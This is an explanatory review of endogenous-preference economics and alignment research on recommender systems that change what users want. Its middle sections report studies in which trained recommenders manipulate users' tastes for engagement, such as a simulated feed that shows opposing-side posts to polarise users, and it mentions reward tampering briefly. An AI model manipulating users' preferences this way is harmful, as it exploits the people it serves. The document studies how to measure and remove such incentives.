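# Changing preferences in AI alignment research: why users' preferences were studied more than the AI's own goals

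## What it means for preferences to be endogenous, and whose preferences alignment could apply it to

In economics, preferences are endogenous when the experiences, institutions or interactions that a model describes help to form them. They are exogenous when the economist takes them as given and studies only how people act on them. Most economic theory assumes exogenous preferences, as does most of the mathematics used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In alignment, this assumption can fail for users, because an AI system may change what they want, and for the AI itself, because training changes what it tends to pursue. The question is whether alignment researchers applied the idea of endogenous preferences to users but mostly not to the AI, and if so, why.

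### A taste that moves

The textbook consumer has a utility function u(c), a rule that gives a number to each possible consumption c, with higher numbers for whatever the consumer would choose over the rest. When prices or incomes change, c changes and u stays put. To make preferences endogenous, one adds a parameter θ for the present state of a person's tastes, together with a rule for how it moves:

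u(cₜ; θₜ), with θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, cₜ, Iₜ)

Here I stands for the institutions around the person, such as schools, markets, laws or media.

A small example of habit formation shows the difference between fixed and endogenous preferences. Suppose a woman listens to c hours of music each week and her utility is u(c; θ) = θc − c²/2, where θ is her taste for music, θc is her pleasure from listening, and c²/2 is the value of the time she gives up. Her best choice is then c = θ hours. Her taste changes each week according to θₜ₊₁ = 2 + θₜ/4 + cₜ/4 + I, where I is 1 if her town plays music in public places and 0 if it does not. She starts at θ = 2 and ignores how this week's listening will affect next week's taste. Without public music, she listens for 2 hours in the first week, then 3, then 3.5, and settles towards 4. With public music, she listens for 2 hours, then 4, 5 and 5.5, and settles towards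 6. If her preferences were fixed, she would listen for 2 hours every week in either town.

In the long run the loudspeakers have raised her taste by 2, from the 4 it would have reached without them to 6. Her taste started at 2, so the other half of the rise would have happened anyway. The difference between the preferences a person has after some influence and those the person would otherwise have had is the induced preference shift.

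### The case for saying that nothing moved

Some economists would deny that her taste changed at all. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explaining changes in behaviour by hidden changes in prices and incomes. On their account, a household wants "music appreciation" rather than music itself, and produces it from listening time and acquired skill. Listening builds skill, so each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce and its hidden price falls. She then consumes more of it, as she would any other good whose price had fallen.

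In their model, heroin has the opposite effect. Euphoria today runs down a stock of "euphoric capital", so the user later needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little enough to its cost, heroin use grows while euphoria shrinks. Advertising, in the same model, leads a household to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product delivers more of something the household already wanted.

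The listener's weekly figures fit both accounts equally well, because renaming θ "skill" changes none of the numbers. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis can't be proved directly. They defend it as the more productive assumption, because an economist who answers "tastes changed" tends to stop looking for other explanations. That is a fair point about research habits, but the relabelling also settles the question of welfare in advance. Their model uses one unchanging utility function to evaluate a person's whole life, so a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if somebody had prevented the use. The operator of a video feed could make the same argument about a user who watches more every month.

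### Institutions that form people

*Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998), a long survey of how markets and other institutions affect what people want, takes the opposite view. Bowles uses "preferences" broadly, to mean whatever in a person explains their actions apart from beliefs and abilities, including tastes, values, habits, commitments and addictions. He distinguishes a changed preference from a changed incentive by looking at how the person acts in other situations. For example, a bonus for cooperating has changed a worker's preferences, and not just her behaviour, if she goes on cooperating where nobody pays her to.

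Bowles finds five ways that institutions shape preferences. They frame the choices people face, and their rewards may crowd out inner motives. They affect which norms benefit the people who follow them, for instance by changing how often the same people deal with each other. They set the tasks people practise all day, and they affect who learns from whom through schooling and child-rearing. Bowles cites a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. Their attitudes to family and way of life changed, though nobody had mentioned these subjects to them. Still, Bowles grants that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic, and he knew of none showing that choices made under a market's framing persist once the framing is gone.

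*Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011), a later survey of 50 experimental studies, found that payments commonly weaken, and sometimes strengthen, people's altruism and sense of duty. This evidence is relevant but not conclusive, because an effect that lasts only as long as the payment would fail the test of carrying over to other situations.

Bowles also gives a model of how traits spread. Let a share p of the population have trait x (never lying, say) and the rest trait y. The number of copies that each bearer of x leaves in the next period is

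rₓ = ασ(p − k) + (1 − α)(bₓ − b_y) + 1

where bₓ and b_y are the average payoffs to the two traits, σ is the strength of conformism, α is its weight against payoffs, and k is the share at which conformism pulls neither way. The mix of traits stops changing when ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = b_y − bₓ. So x can hold its place while earning less than y, provided that enough people already have it. Institutions enter by changing who meets whom, what each trait earns, and how people copy one another.

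### Preferences under selection

The last relevant strand of economics drops conformism and uses payoffs alone to explain which preferences spread. For decades, economists took the distribution of preferences in a population as fixed (Alger 2023). Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced an alternative in 1992, called the indirect evolutionary approach. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu 2026) explains it clearly. People act on their preferences, their actions earn them material payoffs such as money or food, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Those preferences need not be for the payoffs themselves.

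This can explain tastes that look irrational, such as wanting to hit back at someone when the damage is already done. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) showed that individuals with an incentive to retaliate can be more successful than those without one. A would-be aggressor who knows about the incentive has reason to hold back. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reviews related results in which altruism is stable where each party's effort helps the other, and spite can be stable where it harms the other. Much depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. According to Ao and Wu, studies usually find that when people meet at random and cannot see them, selection weakly favours simply pursuing one's own payoff.

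Ao and Wu's own model applies the method to people who use AI. Some people are selfish and others are conditional cooperators, who cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. Suppose the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one side exploits the other, plus a private satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. The threshold for cooperating is then a probability of one half. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everybody defects. Ao and Wu then let people delegate to a "moral AI" that cannot defect, and the other side can see when someone is using it. Cooperation returns, but selfish people exploit those who delegate, earn more, and become more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls until nobody wants the moral AI any more.

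In this model, each person's preferences stay fixed and the mix of people changes. In the music example, one person's taste changes. The AI has no preferences and is only a restriction on what its user can do. Selection could instead act on the machines, as in a 2024 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI systems are inside machines that copy themselves.

### Who judges the change

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If those preferences are endogenous, the policy may change them, and it is then unclear whether to judge it by the preferences people had before or the ones they have afterward.

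In the loudspeaker example, the woman shaped by the quiet town has θ = 4. By her utility function, 4 hours of music are worth 8 and 6 hours are worth 6, so she would rather keep her present habits. The woman shaped by the noisy town has θ = 6. For her, 4 hours are worth 16 and 6 hours are worth 18, so she would also rather keep hers.

Without a further assumption, we can't break the tie by noting that 18 is more than 8. Subtracting θ²/2 from the utility function turns it into −(c − θ)²/2. The woman would still make the same choices at any given θ, but both women now score exactly 0, so the apparent gain disappears. Choices show how someone with a given taste ranks the options, but not whether it is better to have that taste or another.

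Jon Elster described the best-known case in which the new preferences look like bad evidence. *Sour Grapes* (Elster 2016, a reprint of a 1983 book) starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls wants "adaptive preferences" when people adjust them in this way to what they can get. For a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps him from the grapes. Yet he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. The preface to the 2016 edition adds that if preferences adapted without limit, the rule "satisfy people's wants" would give no guidance, because every policy would satisfy them.

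The fox is an extreme case, since circumstances can change people's preferences without distorting them. Someone who learns to love music has also adapted to a setting. Bowles concludes only that if institutions form preferences, any evaluation of an institution has to take that effect into account, and economists will then have to confront their old reluctance to rank some ends above others. How far they have done so is open to dispute. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, still calls preference change a "blind spot" of economics, in both explanation and advice, although there is now a large literature on models of how culture passes from one generation to the next.

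In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) applies this worry to AI. Systems that recommend, persuade and personalise can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. Users' choices are then no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

### How AI systems learn what to aim for

The problem arises in AI through the way developers train it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and training adjusts a system's behavior to make that number large. The rule is easy to write for chess, but nobody knows how to write one for "give a helpful answer", so researchers infer a reward function from human choices, ratings or comparisons. This is called reward learning.

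A common formula puts the probability that a person picks A over B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. If people pick A about 73 times in 100, the gap in reward is about 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this to language models. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. They then adjust the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

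The standard version assumes that a single r lies behind all the comparisons, which is the fixed-preference assumption again. Suppose researchers ask the listener to compare 4 hours of music with 6, half the time when her θ is 4 and half when it is 6. She mostly picks 4 hours early on and mostly picks 6 later, by the same margin. The fitted reward function will rate the two equally, even though she was not indifferent at either time. The problem is worse if the AI's own behaviour changed her taste, because the system may then earn reward by changing her instead of serving her. Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes (DR-MDPs) formalise this possibility.

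The reward function is part of the training procedure, and the trained system doesn't necessarily adopt it as a goal. Training strengthens whatever dispositions produced high scores. Several dispositions may score equally well in the situations that training covered but lead the system to pursue different things elsewhere.

### Two sides, and a claim in two parts

θ can therefore represent the preferences of people or the goals of an AI system. On the human side, the preferences that change belong to people whom an AI system affects, such as users, raters, voters and customers. On the agent side, the AI system's own goals or dispositions change, and the institutions in the rule for θ are its training data, reward function, developers' decisions and perhaps the market in which it competes. Work is classified by whose preferences it allows to vary, whether or not its title mentions AI, so Ao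 and Wu belong on the human side. Some cases belong on both sides, as when a chatbot shifts the opinions of the people who rate it and their new ratings then shape the next chatbot.

The requirement that a preference carry over to new situations is also useful for machines. There is little reason to say that a system has a goal if it behaves in a certain way only where training rewarded that behaviour, but there is more reason if the same disposition also explains what it does in settings that training never covered. Applying this test doesn't require deciding whether machines have wants in any richer sense.

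The claim examined here is that alignment research applied the idea of endogenous preferences mainly to humans and rarely to the AI's own goals. Either part of this claim could be false even if the other is true.

The weak point of the first part is the phrase "took up." A large literature on human preferences would not establish it if the papers drew mainly on machine learning, psychology and philosophy and made little use of Bowles, Elster or the models that followed them. Alignment researchers would then have met the same problem on their own. Citations are some evidence that they used the earlier work, and borrowed models are better evidence. The first part would also fail if an equally large body of work on the AI's own goals drew on the same economics.

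Refuting the second part would take a sustained line of research, with later papers building on earlier ones, in which an AI's dispositions vary and are explained by the environment that formed them. A few isolated models of this kind would still be consistent with "rarely". Studies of how an AI with a fixed goal would behave support the second part, even if goals are their main subject.

A search for "endogenous preferences" will miss research on how training produces goals if that research uses none of the economists' vocabulary. If there is a lot of it, alignment researchers did not neglect the formation of an AI's goals. They may still have studied it without drawing on the economics, but the reasons for that would be quite different from the reasons for neglecting the subject.

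## Recommender systems that gain by changing what users want

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos, songs or articles a website shows to each user. Its operator usually scores it on clicks, watch time or some other sign of engagement, and trains it to raise that score. The score can rise because the system learns more about what users like, or because users come to like things that are easier to predict or supply. In the second case users' preferences are endogenous, meaning that the recommendations help change a person's taste θ.

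### Russell's click argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this argument to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that social media companies typically design their feeds to maximise the probability that users click on what they see. In his view, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so on his account the algorithm learns to make people more extreme, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the results.

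If a user clicks on politics 60% of the time and sport the rest, a feed guessing her next click can be right at most 60% of the time, however well it models her. If a month of political posts raises her share of political clicks to 90%, the feed can be right 90% of the time.

The premises are that the operator rewards total engagement over time, that engagement depends on the user's preferences as well as the item shown, and that recommendations can move users towards preferences that produce more engagement. A policy (a rule for choosing what to show next) that moves users this way can therefore outscore one that leaves their preferences alone. Russell's claim about real feeds also requires that training finds such a policy.

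A 2021 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, questioned that last step. The person who started it accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it might be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. The poster also pointed out that a feed can get later clicks by introducing someone to a new YouTube channel. That person may have the same tastes as before and just know about one more channel, much as Stigler and Becker's consumers respond to advertising without changing what they want.

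### Same score, different learning algorithm

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training produces systems that gain by changing what users want. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in a system's input data that the system's behaviour causes. Such a change can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

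They separate three questions about an incentive. It is *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A feed trained only on the next click may score much higher by changing its users, but the incentive stays hidden as long as training never connects today's recommendation with next month's clicks.

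To test whether a learning algorithm acts on such an incentive, they built two "unit tests", simple problems with no users in them. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both, but a prediction above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and lowers the next step's by 1. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the current error, settled near zero and passed.

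The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it gives up reward now for a better position later, as a feed would if it changed what a user wants for later gain. Plain learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended.

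The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning learning algorithms. It runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed. This happened because learners that had happened to make their own situation easier scored well, so the method copied them.

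A longer view of the future is only part of the explanation, since failures occurred even when the copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm also picks up a correlation between cooperation and high rewards, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can make the same mistake without a population of agents. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, despite giving no weight to future rewards, but only from a starting point chosen to produce this result. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

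Their simulation of news recommendation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system shows a type of user an article at the top, that type becomes more interested in the article's topic. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The researchers therefore built in the shift, and tested whether population-based training makes it larger. With this training, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single user type had typically taken over the audience. But when the researchers compared systems at equal accuracy, those with population-based training showed more shift only above 60% accuracy and less below it, so only fairly strong predictors seem to have exploited the effect.

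The simulation includes changes both in who visits the site and in what each visitor wants. The first kind resembles Ao and Wu's model, where the mix of people changes while each person stays the same. The results held only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Part of the system's gain therefore came from losing users who were hard to predict, which may be bad for a platform but doesn't change anyone's preferences.

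As a remedy, the paper proposes "context swapping", in which several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner improves its situation, the next one gets the benefit. This brought the results of both unit tests back to near normal, though with ten learners and copying at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping failed in the news simulation, where the user populations in the different copies grew apart, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. It mostly hampered learning when there was no population-based training, and did little to reduce the drift when there was.

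In the news simulation, users can change while the system's objective, predictive accuracy, stays fixed, so the paper belongs with research on changing human preferences. The unit tests are harder to classify, because they vary the learner's disposition to trade present score for future score, which the training method shapes. The paper treats this as a problem of specification, in which a performance metric states the ends and the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means. It does not describe this as a change in goals, although the same experiment would support that description.

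### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead by design, because reinforcement learning trains them to choose actions that maximise total reward over many steps. They use "user tampering" to mean manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement.

Their analysis uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how a system's decisions affect the world and, through it, the system's reward. In the simplest version, a recommendation changes the recorded history of clicks, and that history determines the reward. To show what this version leaves out, they compare two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover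 photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests, which the authors also call θ. It has an arrow into the next click record, because interests affect clicks, and an arrow from the previous recommendation, because reading affects interests. This opens a second path from decision to reward:

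recommendation → interests → later clicks → reward

A path like this is necessary for tampering but doesn't show that any system will tamper. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the system could gain more reward by influencing the hidden interests. A trained system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended had it been trained in the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition is demanding, but it usefully distinguishes exploiting a change in users from merely causing one. For example, a feed may push people towards extreme content only because that content gets clicks straight away. One participant in the forum thread guessed that training would select the same model even if extreme content did nothing to make people predictable. If so, users might still change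 as a result, but the feed would not be exploiting the change.

The reward rule stays fixed, with a click worth 1 and anything else 0. The paper contrasts this with reward tampering, where a system alters the rule by which it is scored. Here the user is part of the environment, and the system alters how she will respond. Some remedies for reward tampering require that the system's observations reveal nothing about a hidden quantity, in this case the user's interests. A recommender cannot meet this condition, because it relies on clicks to learn those interests. Another remedy would score recommendations against a model of the user's preferences instead of her actual clicks. Unless the model could separate changes the feed induced from those it did not, this would also penalise the feed for adapting to someone who had taken up politics of her own accord.

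Their simulation has five users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and for the centrist they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The system makes 30 recommendations in a row. When it shows left-wing or right-wing users something from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's content rises, up to a maximum of 0.75. This backlash effect is a heavily simplified version of one from research on polarisation in social media.

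A rough calculation shows how changing a user's preferences can earn more clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would earn an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Suppose that eight right-wing posts, an invented figure, were enough to raise her chance of clicking a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75. Those eight would earn 0.8 clicks and the next 22 left-wing posts would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Over 14 posts, starting with the same eight would earn 5.3 clicks, compared with 5.6 from left-wing posts alone.

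The trained system found this kind of detour. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence on centrist and left-wing posts, which let it identify the type of user. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them, and spent the second half of the sequence on left-wing posts. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The simulated backlash did not affect the centrist user, who got recommendations that matched his initial tastes. The system followed the same three phases with four users it had not been trained on.

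The paper also compares the system with a crude rule that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The rule earned similar rewards. The paper treats this as worrying, because training kept converging on the manipulative policy when a nearly equal alternative existed. The result could also support the forum's objection, since a small advantage is easy to lose in noisy data. The comparison can't really decide between these readings, because the crude rule also benefits from polarising its users a little by accident. On average, a third of its random posts would come from the opposing side.

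### Would a deployed system find it?

Both simulations assume that recommendations change users. They show what training can do with such an effect, but not whether real recommendations have an effect large enough for training to use. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. This was a reasonable way to show that the best policy in their simulation involves tampering, but it removes the difficulty a large system would face in finding that policy among millions of items and users. They call for a replication with deep Q-learning, which is closer to industrial practice and has no such guarantee.

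A deployed system would also need to give future rewards enough weight for changing users' preferences to be worthwhile. Reinforcement learning usually sets this weight with a discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Kasirzadeh and Evans used 0.999, so even the thirtieth click kept about 97% of its value. In the invented example above, with a feed that never ends, the eight-post detour increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.91. A stronger or quicker effect on users would lower that threshold.

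Most published industrial systems plan less far ahead. In *RecoMind*, a paper on a framework from Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) write that reinforcement learning "remains scarce" in web-scale recommenders because the catalogues are enormous and rebuilding existing systems is costly and risky. The usual system predicts the user's immediate response to each item and shows whatever scores highest. Their system planned only within a single visit and used a γ of 0.75, at which a reward ten steps away counts for about 6% as much as an immediate one. In an experiment on 40 million users, it still raised the number of videos that people watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81% over a system that optimized one step at a time.

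The training method matters as much as the discount. The system was trained on simulated users, whose responses came from Pinterest's existing prediction model. During a simulated visit, the list of recent videos and reactions changed, but the user's long-term profile did not. The system could therefore learn to exploit a passing mood, if the prediction model had captured it, but not to reshape someone's tastes over months, because no simulated user's tastes changed on that scale. Ben Ayed and colleagues leave planning across visits to future work.

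A recommender described as using reinforcement learning may not plan far ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployed systems OneRec and OxygenREC use it mainly to match the scores of another model that ranks items, and do not optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues, at the Russian company VK, built a music recommender that does plan over a listening session, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, but tested it only on recorded data. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) reports gains in long-term satisfaction in simulated environments.

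However, companies do want to optimise for longer-term results, and some have found ways to do so without long-range planning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) says that retention, or whether users keep coming back, is hard to optimise directly because the signal is rare and late. Its method instead rewards recommendations for what users do soon afterwards, and the paper reports higher engagement and retention in live experiments. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses people's returns to content as its signal. Pinterest deployed that method in its Related Pins feature after an experiment on 24 million users. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that generative models can optimise watch time and retention directly. Each of these approaches includes more of a recommendation's later effects in its score, and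 those effects may include changes in users' tastes.

Selection after short-sighted training can also shape a feed. A company may train its models on immediate clicks and then keep whichever version retains the most users in a long experiment. This resembles population-based training, but it is slower and done by hand. If each version keeps its own group of users throughout, its effects on them show up in its own result, which context swapping was meant to prevent. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, and the selection is probably weak when a company compares a few versions over weeks. In their unit tests, agents failed only with large populations and frequent copying, though 20 learners were enough to increase the drift in the news simulation.

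On this evidence, Russell was right about the incentive but went too far in saying that existing algorithms had learned to act on it. Feeds may still be changing what their users want, since even a short-sighted system can do so as a side effect. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The strict definition of exploitation is of little direct help in measuring it, because it compares a system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. A researcher can switch off that effect in a simulation but not among a platform's real users.

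## Estimating and penalising preference shifts, and what field experiments show

A platform may be able to predict how its users' tastes would have developed without its recommendations, even though it can't observe this. Carroll and colleagues proposed that platforms make such predictions before deploying a recommender. Platforms would estimate how the recommender would change users' preferences, check whether the change looks unwanted, and if so train the recommender to avoid it. The researchers tested the proposal on simulated users, because such estimates can be compared with users' actual preferences only in a simulation.

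### Simulated users who partly choose what to like

In the simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The value of item x to a user with preferences u is uᵀx, the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles to her taste and −1 for its opposite. At each step the recommender offers a slate, a mix of item types in some proportion, and the user has to pick one. The probability that she picks x is proportional to

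(share of x in the slate) × e^(β uᵀx)

where β measures how consistently she follows her own taste. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on where her taste lies, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Offered equal amounts of a perfect match and an item at right angles, a user at 80° picks the match about 73% of the time, and a user at 270° about 98%. A recommender can therefore earn the most engagement from users at 270°. The simulated users start at around 130°.

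The researchers adapted their rule for how tastes change from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), an economics paper by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. In the adapted version, a user expects the next slate to resemble the most common items in the present one, and she tends towards tastes that would make her enjoy those items. She is not very flexible, since she gives her present taste nine times the weight of the new one when she considers a change. Still, a feed that keeps showing one kind of item makes it convenient to like that kind. Because the researchers used the economic model itself and didn't only cite it, this is one of the firmer links between alignment work on users and the economics of endogenous preferences.

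### Learning how tastes move from recorded choices

The estimation method is not given the rule by which users' preferences change. It uses 10,000 ten-step histories that contain only slates and choices. A neural network takes a history as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice formula turns this distribution into predicted picks from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the users' actual picks. The estimated preferences are therefore checked only by how well they predict choices.

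To forecast a new recommender's effects, the method first predicts a user's next preferences from her history. The new recommender then builds a slate, the model draws a simulated choice from it, and both go into the history for the next round. The forecast is the average of many runs.

Existing users pose a further problem because the old recommender may already have changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Comparing this prediction with how the user's preferences actually developed gives an estimate of the induced preference shift.

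All of this requires the researchers to know the choice formula. A user who clicks on more politics may have come to like it more, or she may have the same taste and follow it more consistently. Choices alone don't always show which is true, and according to the paper, several estimates of preferences can fit the same choices equally well. In the tests, a moderately wrong formula did limited harm. It also made predictions of users' choices less accurate, so a platform could notice the problem.

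### Safe shifts and the penalty

Engagement scores do not account for changes in users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues named a few "safe shifts" that they thought unlikely to be bad and treated distance from these as a warning sign, without trying to define good changes.

The paper defines safe preference shifts in two ways. The cruder definition counts only no shift as safe, so it compares the user with her initial preferences. The other uses "natural" preference shifts, which would ideally be how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so the paper uses the preferences she would develop with a recommender that shows items at random.

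They then measured distance by taking the items that users chose under the recommender and asking how much less valuable these would be to someone with the safe preferences:

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

The penalised objective starts with engagement and subtracts both ν₁ times the distance from the user's initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from her natural ones. Both distances include engagement, so the expression simplifies. When ν₁ and ν₂ are both one third, as in the experiments, it is proportional to the sum of the same items' values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

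### What the scores mean

In the main test, the researchers trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the users' true preferences, a setup they call oracle training and evaluation. The short-sighted recommenders considered only the current step, while the planning ones used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planning, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Planning, penalty |
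|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planning recommender drew users away from their initial tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle. The resulting choices scored 7.49 by users' preferences at the time but −0.08 by their initial preferences, so on average users would have felt neutral about them at the start. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the planning recommender scored 6.21 by initial preferences and 5.28 by current ones. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though the score by current preferences fell by about 30%.

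None of this shows that the shifts were harmful. As in the loudspeaker example, earlier and later tastes conflict, and scoring by initial preferences simply favours the earlier ones. So does the penalised recommender, whose choices suit users' old preferences better than their present ones.

The natural baseline doesn't show which shifts are good for users either. Under the random recommender, users drifted mostly towards 80°, and nothing in the simulation makes 80° better for them than 270°. The sum in the bottom row doesn't show this, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it. Their high totals show that the training worked. The paper claims only that its measures can flag a shift for investigation.

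The size of the gap depends on the simulator. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a planning recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences. They put the most rewarding region far from where users began and gave users no option to pick nothing or leave. With β equal everywhere, the recommender would have had much less reason to move users to one particular region.

A platform would also have to rely on the learned model rather than on true preferences. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model, the penalised one still scored far higher, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and its score by natural preferences at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but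 made the worse one look much safer than it was. One likely reason is that the training histories came from fairly random recommenders, none of which steadily pushed users in one direction.

### Removing the incentive instead

A penalised recommender can still gain from changing its users' preferences, because its objective includes engagement under their current preferences. It will change them whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed removing the gain itself.

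"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberately influencing it. Its main example is users' preferences. An ordinary learner picks the action a that maximises the expected reward U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is the delicate state that follows from a. Under a path-specific objective, it maximises U(a, Zā) instead, where Zā is the state that would have followed from some default action ā. The learner then gets no reward through its effect on Z. In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to cutting the arrows from its decisions to the delicate state.

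They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes them and gets 10. A path-specific learner evaluates its options as if the person were still blocking the short route, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. The path-specific learner doesn't try to keep the person in place, whereas a penalty for changing the person's position would give it a reason to.

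For recommenders, the equivalent is to score each recommendation by the clicks it would get from users with their default preferences. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. One of the defaults was a random recommender, the same baseline the penalty uses for natural shifts. Users' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The recommender could still build loyalty, because the researchers had chosen not to treat loyalty as delicate.

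Some drift remained. Even a recommender that learned nothing caused some, because users in that simulation always grow more interested in what they see. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is what the paper calls stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. If the posts that most interest someone also radicalise them, a path-specific recommender will keep showing those posts, just as a short-sighted one would.

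The default is also hard to estimate, because one would need to know how a user would respond to today's feed if she had the preferences that a different feed would have given her, and no such user exists. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions. A simulation can compute them, but its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated users match real ones.

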